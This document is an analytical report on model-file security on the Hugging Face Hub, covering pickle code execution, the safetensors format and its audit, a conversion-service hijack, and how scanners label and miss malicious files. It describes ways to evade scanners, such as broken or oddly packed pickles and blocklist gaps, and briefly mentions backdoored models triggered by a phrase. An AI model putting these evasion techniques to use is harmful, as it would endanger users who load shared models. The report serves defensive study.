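# Hugging Face's account of model-hub security and its safetensors strategy

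## Why Hugging Face allows risky model files and what it asks of users

Hugging Face runs the Hub, the largest public site for sharing machine-learning models. The Hub works much like a code-hosting service. Anyone can open an account, create a repository (a folder that records every change) and upload models, datasets or small applications for others to download. Jensen Huang (2026) reports in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that more than 18 million people use the Hub to share over 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. Huang is the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, which agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face.

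This openness carries a security risk largely separate from how a model behaves once it is running. For years the usual format for model files was pickle, and a pickle file can run a program on the machine of whoever opens it. Hugging Face has not banned these files, but it built and promotes a safer format, safetensors. It also scans uploads, labels suspicious ones, and tells users to load only what they trust.

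### How a pickle can run code

A trained model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts millions or billions of them, and the software stores them in arrays called tensors. A running program holds these arrays in memory, so sharing a model requires writing them to a file. This is called serialization, and loading the file back into memory is called deserialization. In principle, a model file needs only the numbers and each array's name and shape.

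Pickle, Python's built-in serialization format, can store almost any Python object. Some objects are complicated to rebuild, so a pickle contains a list of instructions that Python carries out in order as it loads the file. Most are harmless, such as "put this piece of text here". Hugging Face's documentation page *Pickle Scanning* identifies the dangerous instructions as the ones that import a function by name and the one that then calls it with whatever inputs the file supplies.

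A pickle cannot carry new functions, only the names of functions that already exist on the user's machine. This limit helps very little, because Python includes functions that run any text they receive as a program. An attacker who uses a pickle to call one of these has arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any program on the user's machine with the user's access to files, passwords and networks. The code runs during loading, before the user has asked the model to do anything. The file can still load its data intact, so the user may notice nothing.

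Pickle became so common on the Hub because it is the default format for weights in PyTorch, one of the main software libraries for building models. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that 95 percent of the flagged models it covers used PyTorch, and that around a fifth opened a connection through which an outsider could, in theory, control the user's machine. Many of them seemed to come from a South Korean research network, so they may have been the work of security researchers rather than criminals.

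### The middle ground

Hugging Face set out its policy in April 2024, in a post titled *Hugging Face partners with Wiz Research to Improve AI Security*. It published the post after researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, used a pickle to run their own code inside the supposedly isolated environments where Hugging Face runs models on its servers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiz Discovers Flaws in GenAI Models Enabling Customer Data Theft*, Wiz reported that an attacker might take over either the infrastructure that customers share for running models or the shared systems that build and deploy software. Hugging Face wrote that it had fixed everything related to the exploit and announced that it had become a Wiz customer.

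Pickle gets its own part of the post, under a heading that calls it the "insecure elephant in the room". Hugging Face saw three options:

1. Ban pickle files from the platform.
2. Do nothing about them.
3. Find a middle ground that leaves pickle usable and reduces the danger as far as is practicable.

Hugging Face chose the middle ground "for now", mainly, it said, because people still want pickle. The company argued that many uses are low-risk or only tests, and that for those a familiar, easy format appeals more than a secure one. It wanted people to be free to use the tools they choose, though it admitted that the policy burdened its engineering and security teams. The company adds in its documentation that finding a format everyone is happy with, and getting people to move to it, takes time.

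The low-risk argument is weaker than it looks, because the harm a malicious pickle can do depends on the machine that loads it, not on why somebody loaded it. A student trying out a model on a laptop that holds work passwords may have as much to lose as the operator of a commercial server, and is probably watching less closely.

Hugging Face then listed what it had done to contain the danger. It had documented the risks and built automated scanners, which it used to put warnings on dangerous models. It had provided safetensors, a format that holds no code, and given it first-class support on the Hub to protect people who may not understand the risks. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* covers the format. Hugging Face had also isolated and hardened the parts of its own systems that run models, which means it allows for the possibility that any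 model file is hostile. Attackers still got into its systems in 2026, as Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes.

Hugging Face wrote that ending support for pickle was "not out of the question", though it would weigh the effect on the community first. Nicolas Patry, who created safetensors, asked the post's author to include a blunter call to action, in which he urged people to start replacing their pickle files because the format "may be unsupported in the near future".

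### What falls to the user

Hugging Face describes the move away from pickle as a "shared responsibility", and it asks a lot of users. Its post first advises them to know the contributor, which means using models only from trusted sources and checking whether commits are signed. It also advises them to keep pickle out of production, use safetensors instead, and try models first in a test environment, on a virtual machine cut off from anything valuable. The rest is ordinary good practice, such as multi-factor login and code review by someone with security training. The company says that AI has brought new ways to attack, but that the defences against many of them are old and well known.

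The documentation is more explicit about who is responsible for a bad file. Hugging Face's scanner extracts the functions that each pickle would import, lists them next to the file and highlights any that look suspicious. But Hugging Face warns in a disclaimer that the scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that deciding whether to trust a file remains "your responsibility as a user". The company does not actively audit Python packages, and it maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis. A user who takes the disclaimer seriously therefore has to work out which of the listed functions could do harm, and few people who download models can do that.

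The page is also out of date. In July 2026 it still said the company was "experimenting with" safetensors, although three months earlier Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) had called it the default format for distributing models on the Hub. This is a small lapse but a real one, because the company lists clear documentation first among its mitigations.

A commit is a recorded change to a repository, such as the upload of a new file. A contributor can sign a commit with a private cryptographic key, and the Hub can then check the signature against the matching public key. A valid signature proves that whoever made the commit held that key, but it proves nothing about what the file does. An attacker can put a valid signature on a malicious pickle using their own key. Hugging Face claims only that if a user knows and trusts a person, and that person's key signed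 the commit, it is "pretty safe" to trust the file.

Even that inference can be wrong, because the trusted person may have passed on somebody else's weights without checking them, or may have lost control of the key. Signatures also help only where trust already exists. They are useful to a team that exchanges models among its own members, but almost useless to someone choosing between variants of a popular model from a dozen strangers.

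### The complaint about upstream, and PyTorch's new default

In the Wiz post, Hugging Face also complained that upstream open-source communities (the projects whose libraries write and read these files) and large technology and security firms had been "largely silent" on solutions. It said they had left Hugging Face to work out a philosophy and pay for the protective measures by itself.

This complaint has some merit but is overstated. The Hub can label a file, but it can't control what a library does when it opens that file on someone's laptop. However, in the same post, Hugging Face credits Matthieu Maitre with starting Picklescan, an open-source tool that reads a pickle without running it and flags dangerous functions, and says the tool was built in partnership with Microsoft. PyTorch's developers also already had an open discussion about loading only weights by default, which Hugging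 Face's documentation links to.

PyTorch then made that change. A project developer, mikaylagawarecki, announced it in *BC-Breaking Change*, a notice on the PyTorch developer forum ("BC" stands for backward compatibility). Before version 2.6, the weights_only setting in PyTorch's loading function was off by default, and the function used Python's ordinary pickle module, which imports and calls anything a file specifies. From version 2.6, the setting is on by default, and the function uses a restricted reader. This reader doesn't import anything a file specifies, and it calls only classes and functions on an allowlist of those known to be safe.

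Nothing changes for most people who share plain weights. A file that stores a whole model object, with its structure as well as its weights, now fails to load. Files with other contents, such as arrays from the numerical library NumPy, fail until the user adds the classes they need to the allowlist. Anyone can switch the setting off, which restores the old behaviour and its risk. The notice says only that the change will "incrementally improve" safety, which seems about right because users can switch it off.

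The notice does not mention Hugging Face, so the complaint should not be credited with the change. The notice's recent example of the danger is an intern at the technology company ByteDance who sabotaged large training runs by planting code in checkpoints, the saved copies of a model. Still, the new default protects people who have never looked at a model's page, which no label on the Hub can do.

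### The case for blocking

Critics of the middle ground argue that a platform distributing files on this scale should stop the dangerous ones itself, because a label protects only the people who read it. A developer can download and load a model with a few lines of code without opening its page, and Protect AI, a security vendor, points out that a user who does this sees no warning. Protect AI also found that the Hub applied its warning banners inconsistently. Trail of Bits, the security firm that audited safetensors, wrote in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* that people who download models have "little to no protection" against malicious files. It had uploaded such a file to a test repository, and the scanners missed it. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, made the argument about scale in Chris Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a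 load of models* (2026). He said that what a determined individual can do alone is a smaller problem than unrestricted distribution to everyone. Woodward was talking about models without safety filters, but his reasoning also applies to pickles. When the Hub finds an unsafe file, it warns visitors and, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, advises the repository's owner to remove it, even though the owner is the attacker if the attack is deliberate.

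None of this is a formal demand that the Hub ban pickle. Trail of Bits does not ask the Hub to block anything, and its own tool, Fickling, blocks on the user's machine when a file is loaded. Hugging Face also has a fair reply. Its *Third-party scanner*, a page about a scanner from the software company JFrog, reports that code found within model weights "is not always malicious". A crude block would therefore remove legitimate models too.

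How many legitimate files a block would refuse depends on the detection method. Trail of Bits built an allowlist from 3,000 pickle files in the Hub's most popular repositories, and in its tests the tool caught every malicious file and passed 99 percent of the safe ones. These results are good, but the firm made the malicious files itself by inserting harmful instructions into clean ones, and popular repositories are probably tidier than the rest of the Hub. Even at 99 percent, a block would refuse about 1,000 of every 100,000 harmless files. Users can override a mistaken refusal on their own machines, but a mistaken block on the Hub would make the file unavailable to everyone.

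Still, the three options in the Wiz post leave out a fourth, which is to keep pickle but refuse to serve files that a scanner judges to be malicious. Pickle's low-risk uses and familiarity are reasons not to ban the format, but they don't justify serving a file after a scanner has found an attack in it. Some companies already pay for this kind of protection. JFrog sells a proxy that sits between a customer's network and the Hub and blocks downloads of models it rates as high-risk, while users without such protection get only the label.

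### Where the policy stands in late 2026

As of early December 2026, Hugging Face does not appear to have set a date for ending pickle support, more than two and a half years after Patry's warning about the "near future". In July, its documentation still advised users on how to handle pickle files. In its April 2026 post about safetensors, the company wrote that the risk of running malicious code had been acceptable while the field was young and would become unacceptable as open sharing spread, but it did not announce an end to pickle support. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) doesn't mention one in June either, though this is weak evidence because it covers only a few weeks. The company is working with PyTorch's developers to let PyTorch itself save models as safetensors. If that succeeds, pickle could gradually disappear from the Hub without a ban.

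Hugging Face may soon be making this decision under a new owner, Nvidia, whose $12.93 billion purchase has not closed. Alina Maria Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, relayed a Reuters report that the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". As of December 4, the companies still needed clearance from regulators and were still aiming to close in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has promised that the Hub will stay open to models from every builder and said Nvidia could help improve safety, among other things, but his announcement contains no commitment on pickle.

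## The safetensors format, its 2023 audit and its adoption

Hugging Face can ask people to give up pickle only if they have an alternative. It released one, safetensors, in September 2022.

### How the file works

The file has three parts, in this order:

1. A length field of 8 bytes, which holds one whole number: the size of the header.
2. The header, in JSON, a common text notation for structured data. It gives each tensor's name, number type, shape, and start and end positions. It can also hold short text notes.
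3. The raw numbers, one tensor straight after another.

The loader refuses any header larger than 100 MB. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors* project page, this stops a malformed file from using up the computer's memory.

EleutherAI illustrates the format with an array called "embeddings" that has 10 rows and 100 columns. Its 1,000 numbers take up 4 bytes each, so the header has to give a start position of 0 and an end position of 4,000. Positions count from the beginning of the data, not the file. A second array would have to start at 4,000.

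The loader checks all this before it returns any data. The source code in docs.rs' *tensor.rs* shows that it multiplies the tensor's dimensions by the size of each number and compares the result with the span between the two positions. If the header described a 10 by 100 array but gave an end position of 3,996, the loader would reject the file. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* shows a matching header entry from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The tensor holds 768 four-byte numbers, and its start and end positions are 3,072 bytes apart, which is 768 times 4.

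Nothing in a safetensors file can run, because the loader only reads a length, parses a description and fetches bytes. No field names a function for the loader to call. If an attacker put a program in the text notes, the loader would treat it as text. An attacker could still exploit a bug in the loader, so the format's safety also depends on the quality of the loader's code.

The layout also makes loading faster. A program can look up one tensor's position and read only that tensor, which helps when several processors each need part of a large model. EleutherAI, one of the format's promoters, reports that loading is about 100 times faster on an ordinary processor.

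None of these checks cover how the model behaves. Someone could train a model to misbehave whenever its input contains a certain phrase and save it as safetensors, and the file would pass them all. The file also leaves out the model's structure, so the user needs code from elsewhere to build the model and load the weights into it.

### What the auditors found

In March 2023 the open-source AI research group EleutherAI, together with Hugging Face and the image-generation company Stability AI, hired Trail of Bits to review the safetensors library. The three organizations wanted to make safetensors their default. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reports that two consultants worked from 20 to 24 March, for a total of two person-weeks. They made ten findings: none of high severity, three medium, three low, three informational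 and one undetermined. Trail of Bits reviewed Hugging Face's fixes on 26 April and counted nine of the ten as resolved.

| Finding | Severity | What Hugging Face did |
|---|---|---|
| Loader did not compare tensor positions with the size of the data | Medium | Made the loader reject extra data |
| Size calculations could overflow | Medium | Added overflow checks |
| Too few tests with hostile files | Medium | Added tests and checks |
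| Loader did not check requests for part of a tensor against its shape | Low | Added the check |
| JSON rules left room for different readings | Low | Improved the documentation |
| Most Python dependencies had no set version | Low | Set the versions |
| Loader accepted empty tensors | Informational | Fixed it, then reversed the fix |
| Saving could crash on malformed header data | Informational | Removed the unchecked step |
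| Loader accepted infinite and "not a number" values | Informational | Documented the behaviour |
| Conversion script could run an attacker's code | Undetermined | Added a warning and a confirmation message |

In three of the nine cases counted as resolved, Hugging Face left the underlying behaviour unchanged and documented it or warned about it. The unresolved finding, which concerns empty tensors, is minor. PyTorch and other libraries produce models that contain them, so rejecting them would have broken legitimate files.

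Dahlgren and colleagues single out the first finding in their summary. The loader checked that tensors followed one another without gaps but not that the last one reached the end of the file, so anyone could append data and the file would still load. This allowed polyglot files, which are valid in two formats at once. One program might read such a file as a harmless safetensors model while another read it as a different model with a backdoor, or as an archive of malware. The consultants built polyglots that combined safetensors with four other formats. Their report is itself a polyglot, a PDF that also opens as a ZIP archive with the examples inside.

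Hugging Face fixed this by requiring the last tensor to end at the last byte of the file. In the earlier example, the file must now be exactly as long as the length field, the header and the 4,000 bytes of data combined. Version 0.7.0 of the library still enforces the rule.

Several of the other flaws could let a hostile file crash the program loading it. Such crashes are a nuisance, particularly for a service that constantly loads strangers' models, but they don't give the attacker control. This is largely because the core library is written in the programming language Rust, which stops a program when it tries to read beyond the end of an array. In a language without that protection, the same mistakes can expose or corrupt memory. Dahlgren and colleagues rated memory safety "Strong", the top grade. The core library never switches off Rust's protections, and the layer that connects it to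 Python rarely does.

They gave three areas a "Weak" rating, which means that they found many issues affecting safety:

- **Arithmetic:** the library did unchecked calculations on numbers supplied by the file.
- **Data handling:** it validated some inputs poorly and others not at all.
- **Documentation:** it described the format too loosely for other programmers to write loaders that would agree with Hugging Face's.

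These grades describe the code before the fixes, and the April review did not revise them.

### The advice on JSON and a file signature

The documentation problem led to the auditors' most ambitious advice. The JSON standard doesn't specify how a program should handle a header that lists the same name twice. Hugging Face's loader rejects such a file, but most JSON readers silently keep either the first entry or the last, so two programs could load different weights from one file. The auditors recommended writing a precise specification straight away and replacing the JSON header with a purpose-built binary one in the next version of the format. They also urged Hugging Face to add a version number and a signature "before wider adoption". The signature, a fixed set of opening bytes, would identify the file type and make polyglots harder to build.

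Hugging Face improved the documentation but does not appear to have taken the larger advice to change the file format. Version 0.7.0 still reads a JSON header, and the file still begins with a length instead of a signature. In April 2026 Hugging Face described the same JSON design and promised no breaking changes. By then, a new layout would have required updating every program that reads safetensors.

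The new specification isn't fully enforced either. The copy on docs.rs requires the header to begin with an opening brace. The 0.7.0 code contains a check for this, but the developers disabled it and left a note to add it "when we move to 0.4.0". The gap is probably harmless, since the header must still be valid JSON. But a strict loader could reject files that Hugging Face's own loader accepts, and the auditors wanted to prevent such disagreements between loaders.

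### How the announcement summed up the audit

The first finding in EleutherAI's joint announcement with Hugging Face and Stability AI was that no "critical security flaw leading to arbitrary code execution was found". This is accurate for the code that loads safetensors files. The announcement also mentioned the polyglots, the loose specification and the need for more tests, and the three organisations published the audit in full. But the audit's own summary has a different tone, describing "significant flaws that could impact system confidentiality, integrity, or availability".

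The announcement also leaves out the conversion-script finding, whose title includes "arbitrary code execution". The word "critical" makes the sentence defensible, because the auditors had not settled how severe that flaw was, but someone who read only the announcement would not have known about the flaw.

The headline's claim that the audit "shows that safetensors is safe" is a strong one to base on two person-weeks of work. Trail of Bits warns in the report that its findings are not a comprehensive list of flaws, and the announcement includes the caveat that nobody can prove there are none. The case for the format rests mainly on its design, which anyone can inspect. The audit adds moderately good evidence that the loader's code matched the design after the fixes.

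### The hijack of the conversion service

A program has to open a pickle file to convert it to safetensors. The conversion script in the safetensors repository did this with Python's ordinary pickle reader, so a malicious model could take over the machine converting it. The auditors, from Trail of Bits, didn't know whether the Hub ran this script, or with what protection, so they left the severity undetermined. They asked Hugging Face to add a warning first, and in the long term to switch to PyTorch's restricted reader or remove the script. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation message, and the auditors marked the finding as resolved.

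A year later, the Hub was running the script in a public service that could convert the PyTorch model in any public repository and send the owner a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or ignore. *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, which the security company HiddenLayer released in February 2024, showed that a malicious model could run code inside this service. The warning did not help because it appeared only to people who ran the script from a command line.

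HiddenLayer described two main consequences. An attacker could have stolen the credentials of Hugging Face's official conversion bot and sent pull requests under its name to any repository on the Hub. An attacker could also have stayed inside the service and altered each model that passed through it. The researchers confirmed on the live service that their code could run and reach the internet. They did not take the bot's credentials, and they tested the second attack on a replica they had built.

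The bot had made 42,657 contributions, and both Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. One of the Google models had 3.8 million downloads in a month. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in that model and offered no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Its press release, *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform*, is therefore too strong, though the flaw did create a serious risk for those users.

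HiddenLayer says it contacted Hugging Face before publishing, to give it time to shut the service down or add safeguards. Hugging Face does not appear to have responded publicly. In *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) noticed a burst of 131 conversions on 27 March 2024 and guessed, without direct evidence, that Hugging Face had just released a repaired tool.

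Better isolation would have limited the damage, and following the long-term advice from 2023 would have removed the flaw or made it much harder to exploit. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a separate conversion flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for loading and running models. A user who converted a malicious model file with one of the library's routines could end up running the attacker's code.

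### From an option to the default

Hugging Face introduced safetensors in stages, first making the library a required part of Transformers in 2023. A reviewer of that change on GitHub noted that Transformers would now load weights from safetensors but still save them in PyTorch's format. Hugging Face waited some months to make safetensors the default for saving, so that people with older versions could still open new models. Version 5 of Transformers then removed the unsafe way of saving. overctrl's *release notes* (2026) date version 5 to 26 January 2026, and the *Transformers v5 release notes* call it the library's first major release in five years. The change affects only new files, so the pickles already on the Hub remain.

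On 8 April 2026 Hugging Face handed safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The trademark, code repository and governance now belong to the Linux Foundation. Hugging Face's two core maintainers still run the project day to day and sit on its steering committee, so little has changed in practice so far. But no single company now owns the format, and a company that bought Hugging Face would not acquire it.

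The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) claims that the move "minimizes security risks associated with model architectures and execution". That overstates what the format does, because a safetensors file doesn't contain the model's architecture.

### How much pickle is left

*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) tracked the file formats in popular Hub repositories, those with at least 1,000 downloads a month, from January 2023 to March 2025. By the end, the sample had grown to 16,661 repositories, of which 44.9 percent contained a pickle file. About 21 percent offered only pickle, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel together had more than 500 pickle-only models.

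Nearly half of popular model repositories contained pickle files, but fewer depended on them, because many also held a safetensors copy, which Transformers picks when both are available. Repositories with both formats drew 1.7 billion downloads a month, many of which probably never led to a pickle file being opened. Pickle-only repositories are a better indication of the danger, and they drew more than 400 million downloads a month. Downloads in both groups were still rising two and a half years after the release of safetensors.

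Newer figures look much better. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 929 of them, or 9.3 percent. They also identified pickle more carefully than Kellas and colleagues, who went by file extensions. They used the Hub's scan results and tested most of the files without scan results.

Pickle's share was 44.9 percent in the first survey, which covered popular repositories of any age, and 9.3 percent in the second, which covered only new ones, so the difference does not simply reflect a decline. Together, the surveys suggest that most people who publish new models have stopped using pickle, but that many older models people still download rely on it. Even among the new repositories, Qin and colleagues counted 9,544 pickle-based models, and the most popular, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million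 downloads a month.

### Why owners switch, or don't

Casey and colleagues studied 1,032 model repositories that predated safetensors and whose owners were still updating them in 2024. Of the 418 commits that added safetensors files, 95.7 percent came from owners accepting the conversion tool's pull requests, so it seems that few owners of older models made the switch on their own. Of the converted repositories, 98.7 percent kept their old PyTorch files.

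Most owners ignored the conversion tool's pull requests. Of more than 43,000, 83.5 percent were still open and owners had accepted only 13.9 percent, although acceptance rose from 12.7 percent in 2023 to 30.6 percent in 2024. Hugging Face's own staff accepted 93 percent. Casey and colleagues suggest that outside developers may not trust the tool or the format. Neglect may explain the low acceptance just as well, because anyone can request a conversion of any public repository, and many owners may no longer check theirs. HiddenLayer's findings did give owners a reason to hesitate.

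Some owners gave their reasons. Casey and colleagues read the 27 pull requests that had real discussion, along with 418 posts and code changes from developer sites. Developers worried most about whether the converted model would still work. They reported corrupted files, files that would not load and models that performed worse. In one case, the converted file had lost the model's later refinements and behaved like the original model.

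Faulty conversion seems a more likely cause of these complaints than the format itself, though Casey and colleagues take them as a sign that the format may damage weights. Safetensors stores a tensor's bytes unchanged, and when the auditors saved and reloaded randomly generated tensors, they got the same data back. A Hugging Face discussion also pointed to tied weights, which two parts of a model share. Safetensors handles these differently from PyTorch, so a converter can get them wrong.

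Developers who favoured the switch cited security and speed, though some cared only about speed. One said that the much faster loading of safetensors files mattered more than the precaution. Hugging Face was probably wise to make the format faster as well as safer, since speed could win over people who would never have switched for security alone.

Casey and colleagues advise owners to delete their old pickle files after converting, both for security and to keep the repository consistent. An owner who keeps both files may update only one, and users then get different models depending on which file their software opens. But once the pickle is deleted, software that can't read safetensors can no longer load the model.

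## How the Hub scans and labels files, and what the scanners miss

Many popular models still come as pickle files, so Hugging Face relies on scanners to warn people about dangerous ones. It runs two scanners itself and shows their results alongside those from several security companies.

### From upload to label

On every commit, Hugging Face runs each file through ClamAV, an open-source antivirus engine from Cisco. If the file is a pickle, Picklescan also compares the functions the file would import with lists of safe and unsafe functions.

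Partner scanners add their own verdicts, and visitors see the results beside the file. A file without a badge may not have been scanned yet, or its scan may have failed. If any file looks unsafe, the whole repository gets a warning. In *unsafe-model*, a Hugging Face test repository, a line above the file list reads "This model has 1 file scanned as unsafe". Beside the file, the page lists the one function the file would import, which can run any text as Python code, and includes a link labelled "How to fix it?".

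According to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025), a file's overall label is the most severe verdict from any scanner. A single scanner can therefore trigger a warning that the others cannot cancel.

In their survey of popular new repositories, Qin and colleagues found pickle scan results for 8,859 files. The Hub had labelled 5,840 of them "safe". About a third carried a warning, with 2,998 labelled "caution" and only 21 "unsafe".

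### What each partner adds

Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, has checked files in the Hub's public repositories since October 2024. It covers several formats besides pickle. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by 1 April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models.

These figures come from the vendor, Protect AI, and don't count attacks. Its scanner, Guardian, treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever the code seems to be for. Protect AI reasons that attackers can disguise harmful code as something innocent, so inspecting the code isn't enough.

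JFrog joined in March 2025 with nearly the opposite approach. Its scanner extracts a model's code and tries to determine what it does, so that harmless code can pass. JFrog said more than 96 percent of the models the Hub had marked unsafe after pickle scanning were false alarms. Separately, it said its scanner eliminates 96 percent of the existing false alarms.

JFrog was promoting its own product, but later evidence supports the first claim. Qin and colleagues manually inspected all 21 "unsafe" files in their survey and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models that use a common Python function to look up part of an object by name. Attackers can use the same function, so Picklescan flags it. JFrog had attributed many of the false alarms it found to this function.

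The second claim matters less to visitors than it seems. Even if JFrog's scanner correctly clears a file, the Hub still shows any warning from another scanner. Visitors have to open the individual scan results to see that they conflict.

Cisco updated ClamAV in 2025 to detect dangerous code in common model formats. Before that, ClamAV caught ordinary malware but did not cover pickle attacks. Julien Chaumond, Hugging Face's chief technology officer, said the update offered "comprehensive protection" against both kinds of threat, which overstates what any scanner can do. In the upload test by Digregorio and colleagues, ClamAV found no issue with any of seven malicious files, although only one was an ordinary pickle and it had an unusual file extension.

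In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025) added its scan results to the Hub, with a link from each file to a full public report. VirusTotal gathers results from many antivirus engines, but not all of them are independent of the Hub's own scanners. It already includes ClamAV and said it was adding support for Picklescan, so two warnings on the same page may come from the same tool.

### What happens to a flagged file

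People can still download and load files the Hub has marked unsafe, as Checkmarx's *The Hidden Supply Chain Risks in Open-Source AI Models* pointed out some years ago. In 2026, one of the "unsafe" models in the survey by Qin and colleagues had about 600,000 downloads a month. That model was harmless, so blocking it would have been a mistake.

Hugging Face removes malware, but seems to decide what to remove separately from how it labels files. Its policy, as copied in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, makes malicious code "subject to immediate action". According to ConductAtlas' summary of the policy, *hugging face content policy*, the company can take down content or suspend accounts, and users who disagree can complain to its legal team.

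Visitors can also report a repository. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that a report opens a public discussion, which may warn other visitors but can also alert the attacker.

Hugging Face does not appear to have published a rule for when it removes files that scanners mark unsafe. It could not simply delete every flagged file, because many are harmless and some are test files that the company uploaded.

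### Why a list of bad functions is never complete

A blocklist catches only the functions on it, so an attacker needs just one useful function that it leaves out. Trail of Bits argues that a complete list would have to cover virtually every Python library, which is impossible in practice.

Kellas and colleagues tested ModelScan, an open-source scanner from Protect AI that relies on a blocklist, and found that it missed nine malicious models. Five used functions that were not on the blocklist, and three fetched further content while loading, which a scan of the original file can't detect.

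Picklescan is somewhat better protected, because its list of safe functions lets it flag unfamiliar ones as well. Qin and colleagues built two examples of a new attack that hides which function a pickle will call. ModelScan passed both, while Picklescan flagged them only because they imported something it did not recognise. Harmless models also import unfamiliar functions, so Picklescan can flag them too.

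An allowlist goes further and rejects everything that isn't on it. Hugging Face proposed one in its early documentation on pickle scanning. A file would list the permitted imports, and the Hub would flag any model that imported something else. One line could permit a whole library, such as NumPy, which would be convenient but risky, since a large library may contain functions that an attacker can use. Hugging Face does not appear to have built this system.

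The allowlist that Trail of Bits built for Fickling in 2025 has stricter rules for what belongs on it. A permitted import must not:

- run code or lead to code running
- read or change parts of other objects
- import anything else or give access to objects already in memory
- start loading another serialized file

These rules exclude the lookup function that triggers many of the Hub's false alarms, so they would also exclude the harmless image-recognition models that need it, unless the user made an exception.

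### The two models that Picklescan missed

In early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on the Hub that the scanners had not flagged. Each contained code that would connect the user's machine to an outside address and let someone control it remotely.

The failure came from how Picklescan read the files and had little to do with its blocklist. The attacker had packed the files in an unusual way, which probably kept Picklescan from examining them. The pickles were also broken partway through. Picklescan checked that a pickle was valid before looking for dangerous functions, but Python runs a pickle's instructions one by one until it reaches an error. The harmful code came before the break, so it would run before loading failed.

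ReversingLabs confirmed this with two nearly identical pickles of its own, one valid and one broken. Both ran their code when loaded. Picklescan gave a security warning for the valid file but only an error for the broken one.

The company reported the models on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours and changed Picklescan to find threats in broken files. The response was quick, but it depended on an outside company noticing the models first.

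The files probably posed limited danger to users, because PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them with their unusual packing. Karlo Zanki, the ReversingLabs researcher quoted in CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’*, thought they looked more like a test of a new method than an active attack.

### A test of the Hub's own labels

Digregorio and colleagues tested the whole labelling system, with Hugging Face's permission, by uploading seven malicious files and four harmless ones. Most of the malicious files exploited flaws that the researchers had found in two other model formats and that had been public for several weeks by then.

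The Hub labelled four of the seven malicious files "Unsafe" and two "Safe". The seventh never received a final label because JFrog's scan stayed in the queue, even after a second upload. The Hub also labelled two of the four harmless files "Unsafe".

Eleven files are too few to give a reliable error rate, but the two "Safe" labels show a design fault. Both files used Skops, a format that Hugging Face introduced but none of the scanners supported. Protect AI's scanner returned "No issue", JFrog's returned "not a model", and the Hub combined these results into "Safe". A label such as "not scanned" would have been accurate, and the Hub could add one without a better scanner.

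The rule of showing the most severe verdict helped in some cases, since JFrog's and Protect AI's scanners each caught a malicious file that the other missed. But it also led the Hub to label the two harmless files "Unsafe", because JFrog's scanner had wrongly given that verdict while Protect AI's had given the milder "Suspicious".

### Error rates in larger tests

Three larger studies measured how often tools miss malicious files and how often they reject harmless ones. Kellas and colleagues used 336 models, 84 of them malicious. Qin and colleagues used 1,051, 92 of them malicious. *BEYOND F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) used artificial files in 135 labelled groups, 70 malicious and 65 harmless, and counted variants of the same file only once.

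| Tool | Tested by | Reached a verdict | Malicious missed | Harmless flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picklescan | Qin and colleagues | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| ModelScan | Kellas and colleagues | 100% | 10.7% | 6.3% |
| ModelScan | Qin and colleagues | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| ModelScan | Lan and colleagues | 49.6% | 0% | 0% |
| ModelAudit | Lan and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 92.3% |
| Fickling | Qin and colleagues | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
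| Fickling | Lan and colleagues | 81.5% | 0% | 100% |
| DITTO | Qin and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |
| PyTorch's restricted reader | Kellas and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 37.7% |
| PickleBall | Kellas and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 20.2% |

The last two columns count only files on which the tool reached a verdict, which can make a tool look much better than it is. In the test by Lan and colleagues, ModelScan made no mistakes on the groups it finished analyzing, but it failed to finish 48 of the 70 malicious groups.

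Picklescan is the only tool in the table that the Hub clearly uses. Kellas and colleagues describe ModelScan as part of the Hub, but Hugging Face names Guardian, Protect AI's commercial scanner, which may perform differently from ModelScan. None of the three studies tested Guardian or JFrog's scanner.

Picklescan missed none of the malicious files it scanned, but it could not scan seven others because their packaging hid the pickle. Counting those seven as misses would give it a miss rate of 7.6 percent.

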